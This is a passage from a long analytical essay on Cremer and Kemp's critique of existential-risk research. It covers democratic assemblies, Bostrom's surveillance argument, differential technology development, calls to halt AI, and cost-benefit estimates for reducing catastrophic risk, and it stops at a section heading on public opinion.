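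Cremer and Kemp ask for much more on policy. They say recommendations for reducing risk should go through deliberative assemblies and then "await the approval of a wider pool of ordinary citizens", since those citizens will bear the risk. An elected government can already reject a researcher's advice, so this would add a second democratic check. They do not say who would convene the assemblies or what would happen if assemblies in two countries disagreed about a measure that affected both.

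Cremer and Kemp criticise the field's dependence on very rich donors. They ask for a way of setting priorities that relies more on evidence and that other researchers could repeat, but they do not propose that the public should award grants. The forum post that announced their paper goes further. Among other reforms to effective altruism, it calls for breaking up the big funding bodies, making funding decisions transparent and allowing "bottom-up control" over how money is distributed. One reader called these recommendations more radical than the paper's and asked who could break up a private foundation.

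A person can accept public control of policy but reject public control of grants. Another reader, who defended the paper on several points, argued that democratic funding would make it impossible to back long shots or find neglected problems. If most people already cared about a problem, it would probably not be neglected. This is a good reason to let some donors fund research on their own, but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether a government should put the results into practice.

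### Three reasons for involving the public

Cremer and Kemp's first reason is that avoiding extinction and choosing a long-term future are projects for the whole of humanity, so excluding anyone's views requires a compelling argument. This point about fairness holds even if the public often makes mistakes, but it supports public control of policy better than public control of research. For example, people who would live with the effects of spraying reflective particles into the sky have a claim to be heard on whether to do it, but that doesn't qualify them to calculate how quickly the particles would fall.

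Their second reason is that diverse and inclusive groups reach better judgements than small groups of able people. They base this on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page and on Landemore's extension of it to politics.

The third is that democracy is a fail-safe. Voters are unlikely to tolerate a policy that could kill a large part of the electorate, because they might die themselves. Researchers could then explore arguments with terrible implications, and an assembly would prevent anyone from acting on them. Cremer and Kemp say that existing democracies, though deeply imperfect, already provide this protection. They cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely, that women's suffrage makes violent conflict rarer, and that citizens are often more cautious than their governments.

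### Testing the fail-safe

The evidence on famine supports a fairly narrow conclusion, because a famine is sudden and visible and kills a government's own voters. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that democracies have not prevented malnutrition, which does its damage slowly. Many catastrophic risks resemble malnutrition more than famine, because voters can't see them getting worse. Self-interest also gives living voters little reason to prevent a disaster two centuries from now.

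On war, Cremer and Kemp cite research by Allan Dafoe, John Oneal and Bruce Russett on the "democratic peace". A reader in the forum debate about their paper objected that this research shows only that democracies are less likely to fight one another, not that they fight fewer wars overall. The reader pointed to a review of the evidence in Greg Cashman's book *What Causes War?*, which reports that most studies find either no link between democracy and how often countries go to war or an "exceedingly weak" one. The results also depend on how researchers define democracy, which period they examine and whether they count smaller military disputes as well as wars.

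The reader was right that Cremer and Kemp's claim was too broad, but peace between democracies could still matter a good deal. Ten states form 45 possible pairs of opponents. If five of the states are democracies, ten of those pairs (22%) consist of two democracies. If eight are, 28 pairs (62%) do. If democracies rarely fight one another and the danger between other pairs stays the same, the spread of democracy makes war less likely. But this offers little comfort about nuclear war between the United States and Russia or China, since neither pair consists of two democracies.

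Even strong evidence about wars and famines would not show that democracies refuse extreme measures in an emergency. Cremer and Kemp's own main examples of harmful emergency powers, the Patriot Act and the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, come from a democracy. The COVID-19 lockdowns confined whole populations to their homes, often under emergency powers. Another forum reader noted that they were often extremely popular and seemed to have saved many lives. The public may therefore have been right to accept them, but their popularity shows that frightened voters will agree to severe restrictions.

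In Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025), an interview about his book *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp said that people become much more likely to adopt authoritarian values when they feel threatened. Members of an assembly who had just heard evidence about a possible extinction would presumably feel threatened too. Kemp argued that random selection keeps out people who crave power and that short terms give members no time to be corrupted by it, but these safeguards don't address the effects of fear.

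Caution about one danger can also make another worse. Cremer and Kemp note the common complaint that the public is too risk-averse about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and they take this as evidence that citizens are not complacent about catastrophe. But a public that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, which is itself a response risk.

The fail-safe argument is most convincing for a policy that would openly sacrifice large numbers of living people, and much weaker for surveillance or emergency powers, which are presented as protecting voters. Assemblies might do better than parliaments or referendums in these cases because their members have time to hear objections, but evidence about how whole countries behave cannot show whether they would.

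### From climate assessments to juries in boardrooms

Kemp soon applied the proposal to climate change. In *Climate Endgame*, he and several climate scientists had called for more research on the worst possible outcomes of warming, and later in 2022 they defended the paper against critics in a series of short replies. One of these, *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), repeated their recommendation that assessments of catastrophic climate risk should feed into open, deliberative decision-making, and cited the 2021 paper for the idea that this provides "democratic safeguards".

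The legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and R. K. Craig suggested that an independent government agency, similar to the US Geological Survey, assess extreme climate scenarios. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) did not rule out such an agency but thought other countries would question its legitimacy if it belonged to one government. They wanted a special report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They treated policy responses as related to risk assessment but separate from it, and opposed any undemocratic process for developing them, particularly for drastic measures such as forced relocation. They noted that deliberative bodies already take evidence from experts.

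This divides the work more clearly than the 2021 paper does, with scientists assessing the danger and citizens deliberating about the response. It also shows that a legitimate process can have drawbacks. Kemp and his colleagues conceded that the panel is slow and that its consensus rule tends to produce lowest-common-denominator conclusions, which is a serious problem in a report on extreme outcomes.

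Researchers in the field have also tried participatory methods on their own community. In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (2023), Beard, Cooke and colleagues, including Kemp, described an exercise in which participants produced and evaluated stories about the field's possible futures. They concluded that the community needed ways to resolve conflicts and should think harder about what it was trying to achieve. The exercise concentrated on the community around Kemp's Cambridge centre, so it involved more people in planning the field's future but did not give the general public a say.

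Cremer and Kemp keep the original recommendations in the 2024 version of the paper, but they write more about power in their new summary. They describe the techno-utopian approach as aligned with the interests of elites who themselves contribute to existential risk. Cremer and Igor Krawczuk have similarly argued that the risks of artificial intelligence are an old problem of politics, power and control.

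*Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp's history of societal collapse, centres on power. He argues that growing inequality made past societies fragile, and that a few states and companies now produce most of the largest global threats. The book praises Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, according to the headline of The Irish Times' 2025 review. In the Mongabay interview, Kemp proposed placing citizens' juries alongside company boards and legislatures. A company would need approval from both its board and its jury for decisions such as the one he said oil companies made in the 1980s to bury their own research on climate change. He also called for a global minimum wage and a $10 million cap on personal wealth, which a group of countries could introduce first, ideally with at least one powerful member.

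In 2021 the assemblies were mainly meant to restrain researchers and the governments they advised, whereas the juries would restrain the organisations that create the dangers. Kemp's example is the first test of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico in 1945. He asked what a jury of farmers, cleaners and nurses would have decided if they had known that the physicist Edward Teller had calculated a very small chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb. Kemp said that everyone he had asked thought the jury would obviously have rejected the test. But the war with Japan was still going on, and a real jury would also have heard the military's case for the test, so the decision is less obvious than he suggests.

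A jury with a veto suits the fail-safe argument because its task is to stop dangerous projects, but it could also stop protective ones, such as a vaccine factory or an asteroid-deflection test that carried some risk of its own. *‘Goliath’s Curse’* (2026), Resilience's review of Kemp's book, criticises him for failing to identify the path that societies urgently need to take. The criticism has some force against the juries, because they would limit the power of the same companies and governments that would have to accept them.

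## How existential-risk researchers answered the critique

The fullest exchange about *Democratising Risk* took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, under Cremer's post announcing the paper. Many commenters agreed with parts of it and were glad she and Kemp had published it. They mostly objected that it was unfair to other researchers, misdescribing their views and leaving out the best arguments for them.

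### Whether the approach exists

Some reviewers of the drafts told Cremer and Kemp that the techno-utopian approach did not exist, or at least did not dominate the field. They thought existential-risk researchers already had a wide range of views. Cremer reported these objections without naming the reviewers, so any evidence they had is missing from the debate.

In the paper, Cremer and Kemp rely on the gap in citations between Bostrom's papers and a rival framework, and on the contents of the field's best-known books. They add that the techno-utopian approach seems to appeal to funders. As an example, they say it is strongly echoed in the "Most Important Century" essays by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy.

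The books are better evidence than the citations, because researchers often cite a paper for its definition without sharing its author's moral views. The rival framework also had a different purpose, since it offered a new way of analysing risks but, as Cremer and Kemp themselves note, no new definition of existential risk. A better test would be to sample the field's papers and count how many of their conclusions would change if the authors gave up total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism.

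One forum reader, who accepted most of the paper's core claims, doubted that much depended on the three views. The reader wrote that most authors in the field held some version of them, which was a symptom of the field's lack of diversity, but that most modern work on longtermism did not rely on them. Cremer wrote that longtermism need not be techno-utopian in theory but usually is in practice, citing the futures that longtermists describe and the value they place on growth. These are good evidence of what longtermists hope for, but they do not show that those hopes affect longtermists' estimates of risk.

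Hudson, one of the harshest critics of Cremer and Kemp's paper, still thought its description of the techno-utopian approach was accurate (*All of Rubi J. Hudson's Comments + Replies*), so the reviewers' denial that the approach exists looks weak. It is harder to settle how far the approach controls the field's conclusions. Cremer and Kemp are also not entirely consistent about what should happen to it. In the paper, they encourage researchers to revise or abandon the approach. On the forum, Cremer said it should not be abandoned entirely, and that researchers who like it should continue using it without pressing everyone else to do the same.

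### Bostrom on surveillance

The sharpest complaint about accuracy concerned Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In that paper, Bostrom uses the term "black ball" for a hypothetical technology that destroys civilisation. It could be a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make, a way for one state to destroy another without fear of retaliation, an experiment that goes catastrophically wrong, or a technology whose small individual harms add up to a global disaster.

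Easily made weapons provide the most direct argument for mass surveillance. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 potential attackers, and a police force that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight. Ordinary policing would not be enough because it tolerates some failures.

Cremer and Kemp wrote that Bostrom "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems". A forum reader called this very uncharitable. Bostrom's claim was that extreme surveillance is one of the few ways out if technological progress makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, and he was not sure that this condition was true. He also warned that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make people timid and conventional, and that a captured world government might end political progress for good.

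Cremer replied that Bostrom's private intentions did not matter because the critique was about how people might justify extreme actions, which depended on who read him and what they took from his work. She pointed out that he had published in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had written an article for Aeon magazine that asked readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation". He had also presented the idea in a TED talk, which Cremer and Kemp say had over 2.5 million views.

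The first reader was not satisfied, and said Cremer and Kemp could have acknowledged Bostrom's caveats and then argued that he took the dangers of his solution too lightly. The reader thought this would have been fairer, with little downside. Another reader made roughly that argument, saying that a few sentences of warning were far too little for a policy article about global surveillance. In this reader's view, Bostrom should either have published the article as pure philosophy, without the policy box, or dealt properly with the history of totalitarian surveillance.

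The paper's critics are right about the wording, since "argues for the need" turns Bostrom's conditional claim into a recommendation. But the condition is a weaker defence than his defenders suggest. In the policy box, he wrote that in some scenarios the surveillance system "would need to be in place before the technology is invented". A government that accepted this would have to build the system before it knew whether the world was vulnerable. One forum reader also observed that many people who discuss the vulnerable world hypothesis seem to think it is probably true.

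Cremer's point about audiences is a prediction about what readers will do. She showed that Bostrom sought a wide audience but gave no example of anyone using his article to justify surveillance. Longtermists also don't have to agree with Bostrom. *response to torres the case against longtermism*, a forum post answering another critic, Émile P. Torres, denies that longtermism requires support for surveillance.

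### Differential technological development

Many existential-risk researchers prefer to change the order in which technologies arrive rather than ban the dangerous ones. They call this differential technological development. If a new kind of biological weapon would become possible in 2040 and a defence against it in 2045, the world would be exposed for five years. Governments could close that gap without a permanent ban by bringing the defence forward three years and delaying the weapon by two.

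Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years in advance which technologies will be dangerous. Technologies also depend on one another, so speeding up one may speed up another. A machine-learning tool that identifies new pathogens could help a vaccine laboratory or someone building a weapon. Cremer and Kemp see no explanation of why controlling the world's research so precisely would be easier than imposing a simple ban or moratorium.

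Hudson found this remark "egregious" and asked whether none of the paper's twenty or more reviewers had been able to explain the case for the idea. Cremer answered that arguments for it existed, including on the forum, but that it lacked enough peer-reviewed support to be the cornerstone of a policy on existential risk. She also thought it unreasonable to expect a reply to every hypothetical counterargument. Hudson responded that the paper needed to address only the most obvious ones.

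A single country or foundation can speed up a protective technology by paying for it, whereas a ban fails if one capable state ignores it. Cremer and Kemp should have discussed this difference, but it supports only the half of the strategy that speeds up protective technologies. Slowing down dangerous ones requires much the same cooperation as a ban, so their question is a good one to the extent that the strategy depends on delay.

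Cremer also objected that the field had adopted differential development with almost no peer-reviewed research, while reviewers demanded unusually strong proof for the case for democracy. The complaint is fair, but bans should meet the same standard, and the paper offers little evidence that they would work better. The forum reply to Torres defends differential development by assuming that technological progress as a whole is hard or impossible to stop, and concedes that one may reasonably question this assumption.

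### Whether anyone can stop a technology

The charge of technological determinism covers several beliefs. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" holds that if technological development does not cease, people will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities. A second view is that military and economic competition selects for useful technologies, so states will almost certainly build anything that gives them a strong strategic advantage. Many effective altruists claim only that trying to control technology is a poor use of limited time and money.

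Cremer and Kemp say that all of these views lead researchers to ignore bans, but the views call for different replies. Someone who thinks bans are a poor use of resources could change their mind after one successful campaign. Bostrom's conjecture is conditional and concerns the long run, so it is compatible with a delay of fifty years, which might be all the time safety researchers need.

Cremer and Kemp cite historical cases against the competitive view. People used glass and steam engines for ceremonial purposes for centuries before putting them to more practical use. In the early industrial revolution, water mills were more reliable and efficient than coal-fired engines, but factory owners chose coal partly because it let them build in cities, where many poor people were looking for work. These cases show that politics and chance affect when and how people adopt a technology. They are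 weaker evidence that a society can do without a technology, since the steam engine spread anyway.

Cremer and Kemp's main example of deliberate restraint is the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which followed American attempts during the Vietnam War to extend the monsoon season and disrupt enemy supply lines. They credit the convention with the apparent decline in research, but states may have found the technology easy to give up because it didn't work.

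Both explanations fit the fact that weather never became an important weapon. Telling them apart would require an example of a state that abandoned a promising technique because of the treaty, and Cremer and Kemp do not give one. The convention also left peaceful uses legal, and China and other countries still seed clouds to produce rain. The example therefore suggests that states can agree not to use a technology against one another, which is much easier than agreeing not to develop it. AI is a particularly hard case because it already works and makes money.

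Another forum reader saw a conflict between wanting to end technological development and opposing global governance. The reader argued that the United States, China and Russia were unlikely to give up the military and economic benefits of new technology unless an international authority made them do so. Existential-risk researchers, in this reader's view, treat progress in AI as inevitable because they doubt that such an authority will exist. A treaty on one technology would require much less than a world government, but it would still need inspections and penalties, and Cremer and Kemp say little about either.

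The critique changed some minds. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher who also recommended grants, wrote that the paper had led him to put less weight on technological determinism. He still thought advanced AI would be hard to stop, because economic pressure was strong, research was spread across many countries, and experts did not agree that slowing AI development would be good. But he wanted more research on ways to influence technology besides differential development. Someone else wrote that many people working on AI safety and biosecurity would be delighted to learn that stopping a powerful technology was possible.

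### Calls to halt AI

In 2021 one forum reader said that proposals to stop or regulate AI came up regularly in the community, and another asked whether any were public. By the end of 2025 there were several prominent ones, including two from the Future of Life Institute. Its co-founder Max Tegmark wrote *Life 3.0*, which is on Cremer and Kemp's list of techno-utopian books. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The requirement for public support is close to what Cremer and Kemp had asked for.

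The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of AI, wants an internationally coordinated effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared its position with a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to accelerate, and with the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which focuses on present harms. They argue that existential-risk advocates, like the other two camps, present the future of AI as predetermined.

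That charge does not fit the institute's demand for a halt very well, since campaigning to stop a technology implies believing it can be stopped. The institute treats disaster as close to certain if someone builds a superintelligence that does not share human goals. This view is deterministic about what the technology would do, but it leaves people free not to build it.

Oldenburg and Papyshev examined only one text from each camp, so their study cannot show how many existential-risk researchers favour a halt. Many AI safety researchers work for the companies that build the most advanced models, and presumably would rather make the models safer than stop building them. Still, Cremer and Kemp described a field that recommends safety research and rarely considers a moratorium, and that description is out of date. The newer proposals are also evidence against any claim that belief in a high-tech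 future rules out stopping a dangerous technology.

### Too many arguments in one paper

Several readers complained about the paper's scope. John Halstead, a political philosopher who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought it too wide-ranging to engage with because it covered expected value, democracy, particular risk estimates and, as he read it, arguments for shrinking the economy. Halstead had a stake in the dispute, since Cremer and Kemp had criticised his work on climate change for failing to define existential risk.

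Another reader pointed out that the paper never mentions economic growth. A third thought Halstead's interpretation was reasonable, given Cremer and Kemp's remark that people who value virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent. This reader did find it abhorrent, citing an infant and child mortality rate of 48.6%. Others replied that opposing one technology, such as facial recognition, does not mean opposing progress in general. Cremer said she and Kemp took no position on shrinking the economy. Readers spent much of this exchange trying to work out what the two believed, which supports the complaint about scope.

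Hudson thought the paper was "biting off too much at once" and that it often asserted that a case against the approach existed, with only a citation or two in support. Hudson would have preferred one section argued thoroughly. Cremer answered that a paper on one section, such as differential development, would not have been a critique of the whole approach. She wrote that readers should treat the paper like a research agenda, because it listed open questions and did not argue against the approach. Hudson replied that pointing out unanswered questions and doubtful assumptions *is* a way of arguing against something.

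Hudson is right that a paper that calls an approach flawed and risky has to consider what its defenders would say. The critique's breadth is easier to justify, because several of the criticisms concern how the parts of the approach reinforce one another.

The critique's treatment of expected value might have benefited from a fuller discussion. Halstead thought it unfair to present Pascal's mugging as a flaw in the techno-utopian worldview, when people who held that worldview had drawn attention to the problem and were doing most of the work on it. The alternatives to expected value also had serious problems. If people should ignore very small probabilities, for example, then most Americans should not vote, because in most states the chance that one vote decides a presidential election is below one in ten million.

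Suppose the better candidate would bring benefits worth $1,000 to each of 300 million people. A one in ten million chance of deciding the election would then have an expected value of $30,000, far more than the cost of an hour at the polling station. But Cremer and Kemp had suggested either a simple probability threshold or a test of plausibility, meaning consistency with background knowledge. Halstead's objection works against the threshold but not against the plausibility test, which would rule out a wizard's offer of quadrillions of happy days without ruling out voting, since close elections do happen.

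## Does the case for preventing extinction depend on the three assumptions?

Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral views give reasons to fear extinction, but they call the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism weak. Several of the field's defenders reply that total utilitarianism, transhumanism and strong longtermism make little difference in practice, because the risks are large enough to worry almost anyone.

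### A modest future at one per cent

In the forum debate about Cremer and Kemp's paper, Adam Gleave imagined someone who rejects most of the techno-utopian approach. This person wants eight billion biologically unmodified people to keep living happily on Earth for another 100,000 years, and values future generations at only 1% of the present one. Gleave thought this person would, for many practical purposes, make the same decisions as a techno-utopian.

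If people live for 80 years, 100,000 years is long enough for 1,250 successive populations of eight billion:

8 × 10⁹ × (100,000 ÷ 80) = 10¹³ lives

If each of these lives gets 1% of the weight of a present life, together they count for as much as 10¹¹ present lives, or 12.5 times the present population. So even without digital minds or settlements in space, losing the future would still be much worse than the deaths of everyone alive today.

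The example does not rely on transhumanism and discounts the future heavily, but it still adds up the value of lives that have not begun. Someone who sees no value in creating additional happy people would give those lives no weight, so the total would be zero. The result also depends on how one discounts. Keeping the population at eight billion, with 80-year lives, takes 100 million births a year. If each birth counted for 1% less with every year of delay, all future births would be worth about ten billion present lives, only 1.25 times the present population.

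### Thorstad's corrections

The 10¹³ lives also depend on humanity surviving every other danger for 100,000 years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that longtermists often forget this. For the sake of argument, he adds up the value of all present and future lives, as a total utilitarian would, and still gets much lower values for reducing existential risk than longtermists usually do.

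Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. If every century carried that risk of extinction, humanity could expect only about five more centuries after surviving this one. Gleave's 10¹³ future lives would shrink to about 5 × 10¹⁰, and at a weight of 1% they would count for a sixteenth of the present population. If the risk in later centuries were instead one in a thousand, they would count for almost eight times the present population under the same moral view.

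High risk therefore weakens the longtermist case for preventing any one disaster, even though it sounds like a reason to do more. Preventing one disaster saves only a short future if something else will probably destroy humanity soon. Many longtermists avoid this problem by assuming that we live in a "time of perils", after which risk will become very low and stay there.

Thorstad also criticises Bostrom's estimate that a 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth a hundred million lives. The estimate assumes that humanity could last another billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below two in a million in each of ten million centuries. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists' estimates for this century. The seemingly tiny reduction may therefore be enormous, and most of it would have to happen in centuries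 that people today can hardly influence.

To show how much this matters, Thorstad reworked Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's study of a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its present level. The table gives his results for one of their three models.

| Assumptions | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | $18 to $50 |
| Extinction risk from all causes is 20% per century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
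| Risk is 20% per century, and the programme lowers only this century's biological risk | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| Risk is 1% per century, and the programme lowers only this century's biological risk | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad's benchmark is about $100 per year of life, roughly what the best global health charities achieve. All of the corrected figures in the table are far worse, but in the model with the highest biological risk, the assumptions in the last row give a better figure of $13 to $50. Thorstad adds that the original study assumes a population of ten billion for a million years, while standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below one billion.

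These corrections matter much less if the time of perils is real, because getting through this century would then secure a very long future. But given these corrections, a person can accept all three assumptions and still reasonably prefer to spend money on fighting malaria.

### Counting only people alive today

Another argument does not depend on the value of future generations. Suppose the American government could reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill all 330 million Americans by a tenth of a percentage point, such as from 1% to 0.9%. This would save 330,000 lives in expectation. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules, so the reduction would be worth about $3.3 trillion.

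Shulman and Thornley make a more cautious version of the calculation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), which Thorstad edited with Jacob Barrett and Hilary Greaves. They propose a programme that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. It would fund prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety.

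They assume that the programme would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least five billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive, and that share alone exceeds what the programme costs.

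The weakest estimate is that the programme would reduce the risk of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine many worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and say the programme would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what the estimate means but is not evidence for it. If the true reduction were half as large, the benefit would be $323 billion and the programme would fail their cautious test. The programme would still pass comfortably with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%.

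The case for preventing pandemics is much firmer, and it doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Reducing the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic part of the programme would cost.

### Moral reasons that do not add up lives

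Cost-benefit analysis still adds up benefits across people, which some moral theories reject. Contractualists, for example, hold that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare the strength of each person's own objection, so a huge number of small complaints does not automatically outweigh one serious complaint.

Finneron-Burns bases her view of extinction on contractualism. She argues that the loss of future lives does not make extinction wrong, because people who never exist have no standpoint from which to object. She also denies that the loss of rational life and civilisation makes it wrong. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result, her account would give no reason to call extinction wrong.

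A contractualist could still support Shulman and Thornley's programme. It would cost about $1,200 per American over ten years and reduce each person's chance of dying by about one in 1,800. Most people would probably think that a fair price for their own safety, so the case for the programme doesn't have to rely on a vast total of lives. A contractualist would find it much harder to support a policy that imposed serious sacrifices on living people for a tiny increase in the chance that trillions of others will exist.

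Other theories give extinction special importance without counting future lives. In *The Precipice*, Ord draws on Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. People today inherited their languages, sciences and institutions from thousands of earlier generations, and might have a duty not to be the generation that ends the chain. Someone who accepts this duty could agree with Parfit that the death of the last 1% of humanity matters far more than its share of the deaths, without valuing posthuman life or the settlement of space. But the idea of a partnership doesn't determine how much a government should spend to reduce the risk by a given amount.

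### How much a democracy can ask

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but argue that democratic governments should not base policy on its strong form. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, even a small reduction in risk could justify almost any sacrifice by living people. A government might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To pay for this, it might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Most citizens would stop supporting such a government. Shulman and Thornley also say that longtermists have moral reasons to respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

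This is close to Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the techno-utopian approach could justify extreme measures against the public's wishes. A longtermist could answer that there are limits on what anyone may force other people to give up, however large the benefits. That is a good answer, but it means something other than the value of the future determines those limits.

Shulman and Thornley think a government using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. Both governments would adopt the cheapest and most effective measures, and later measures would have less risk left to remove. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading beyond 1,000 people, and if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection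 would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but the second one adopted would remove only a quarter of a point.

Cost-benefit analysis would still put little value on refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild, because refuges would save very few people alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that longtermists persuade citizens to pay for refuges voluntarily. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. This would leave the decision with the public, as Cremer and Kemp want, though cost-benefit analysis measures what people would pay and involves no deliberation.

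### Which priorities survive

Another reader in the forum debate wanted the field to concentrate on priorities that are plausible under many moral views, and thought that AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change all qualified. That seems right if the question is whether governments should do *something* about these dangers. Thorstad, a persistent critic of longtermism, agrees about pandemics. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast Bio(un)ethical, he praised effective altruists for warning about pandemics before COVID-19. But he said that work can be beneficial without being the best use of money, which is what longtermists usually claim it is.

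Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost $400 billion. If it reduced the chance of five billion deaths by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. At half a percentage point, which they consider a better estimate, the cost would be $16,000 per life. GiveWell estimates that bed nets save a life for about $5,000. A government that is mainly responsible for its own citizens could still choose the programme, but a donor who cared equally about everyone alive today would have reason to buy bed nets first. That donor might still have reason to spend money on preventing catastrophes, because some parts of the programme may be much cheaper than the average and $400 billion is more than could be spent on bed nets at that price. But on these figures, preventing catastrophes would not be an overwhelming priority.

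The order of the risks also changes. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, but the chance of a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's potential at 0.1%. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 3%, thirty times as high. Someone who cares mainly about the long-term future would therefore put pandemics far ahead of nuclear war, while someone who cares about the billions who could die would put the two much closer together. Shulman and Thornley accept that a strongly longtermist government would probably move money from nuclear risk to AI and pandemics.

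The idea that stagnation is an existential catastrophe has the least support from other moral views. Under Bostrom's classification, even the future that Gleave's imaginary person wants could count as an existential catastrophe. People who value only present lives might regret the medicines that a stagnant society never invents, but they would have no reason to consider stagnation comparable to extinction.

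Gleave himself thought the case for existential-risk research was "many orders of magnitude weaker" for people who care mainly about the near term. He suggested that researchers could analyse a policy separately by the existential risk it removes and by the years of healthy life it saves for people today. Readers could then see which recommendations depended on the value of the distant future, which would give Cremer and Kemp much of what they want.

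### If the risk from AI is high and near

High estimates of AI risk strengthen the present-day case. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from a comparison with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. He calculates that at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

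The right amount to spend also depends on how effective the spending would be. In Jones's main example, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction, realised after ten years. Half of that risk is impossible to remove, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. With no weight on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5%, this falls to 8.3%. If it is below about 0.24%, Jones's equation implies the government should spend nothing. When he varied his assumptions at random, the average was over 8% of GDP, and most cases justified spending at least 1%. These results are striking for a purely selfish calculation, but they depend on Jones's assumptions about how effective the spending would be.

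The argument therefore moves the disagreement from moral philosophy to forecasting. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found a median estimate of 5% or 10% for existential risk, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley note that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on researchers' answers. Their own case does not depend entirely on AI. Without AI, their estimate of an American's chance of dying in a global catastrophe over the next decade falls from about 1% to 0.45%, which is still several times the risk of dying in a car accident.

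Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruists had focused more on AI in 2024 and 2025, and that some now argued people didn't have to be longtermists to worry about it. He does not think existential risk is very high and considers the focus on existential risk from AI a mistake. In his view, lobbying about extinction caused a backlash against all AI regulation, including rules on fraud and deepfake pornography. He mentioned a failed bill in California, but one failure cannot show that a narrower bill would have passed. Pierson replied that jobs and grants for work on other AI risks seemed plentiful.

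Even if everyone agreed on the level of risk, their moral views would affect how fast they wanted to develop AI. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality. Suppose advanced AI would either kill everyone immediately or extend a person's remaining life from 40 years to 80. Someone who wanted only to maximise their own expected years of life would accept any risk of death below 50%. Someone who also cared about later generations would have a strong reason to wait until the technology was safer. In this case, a longtermist would be more willing to support a moratorium than a person who cares only about people alive today.

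## What the public thinks about extinction and the long-term future

Cremer and Kemp cited only two psychological studies of public opinion when they called the techno-utopian approach a fringe position, but they argued that experts need strong arguments to dismiss the public's moral intuitions. Researchers have since run larger surveys in more countries, which provide a good deal of evidence about public views on extinction and future generations but much less about transhumanism.

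### Is extinction uniquely bad?

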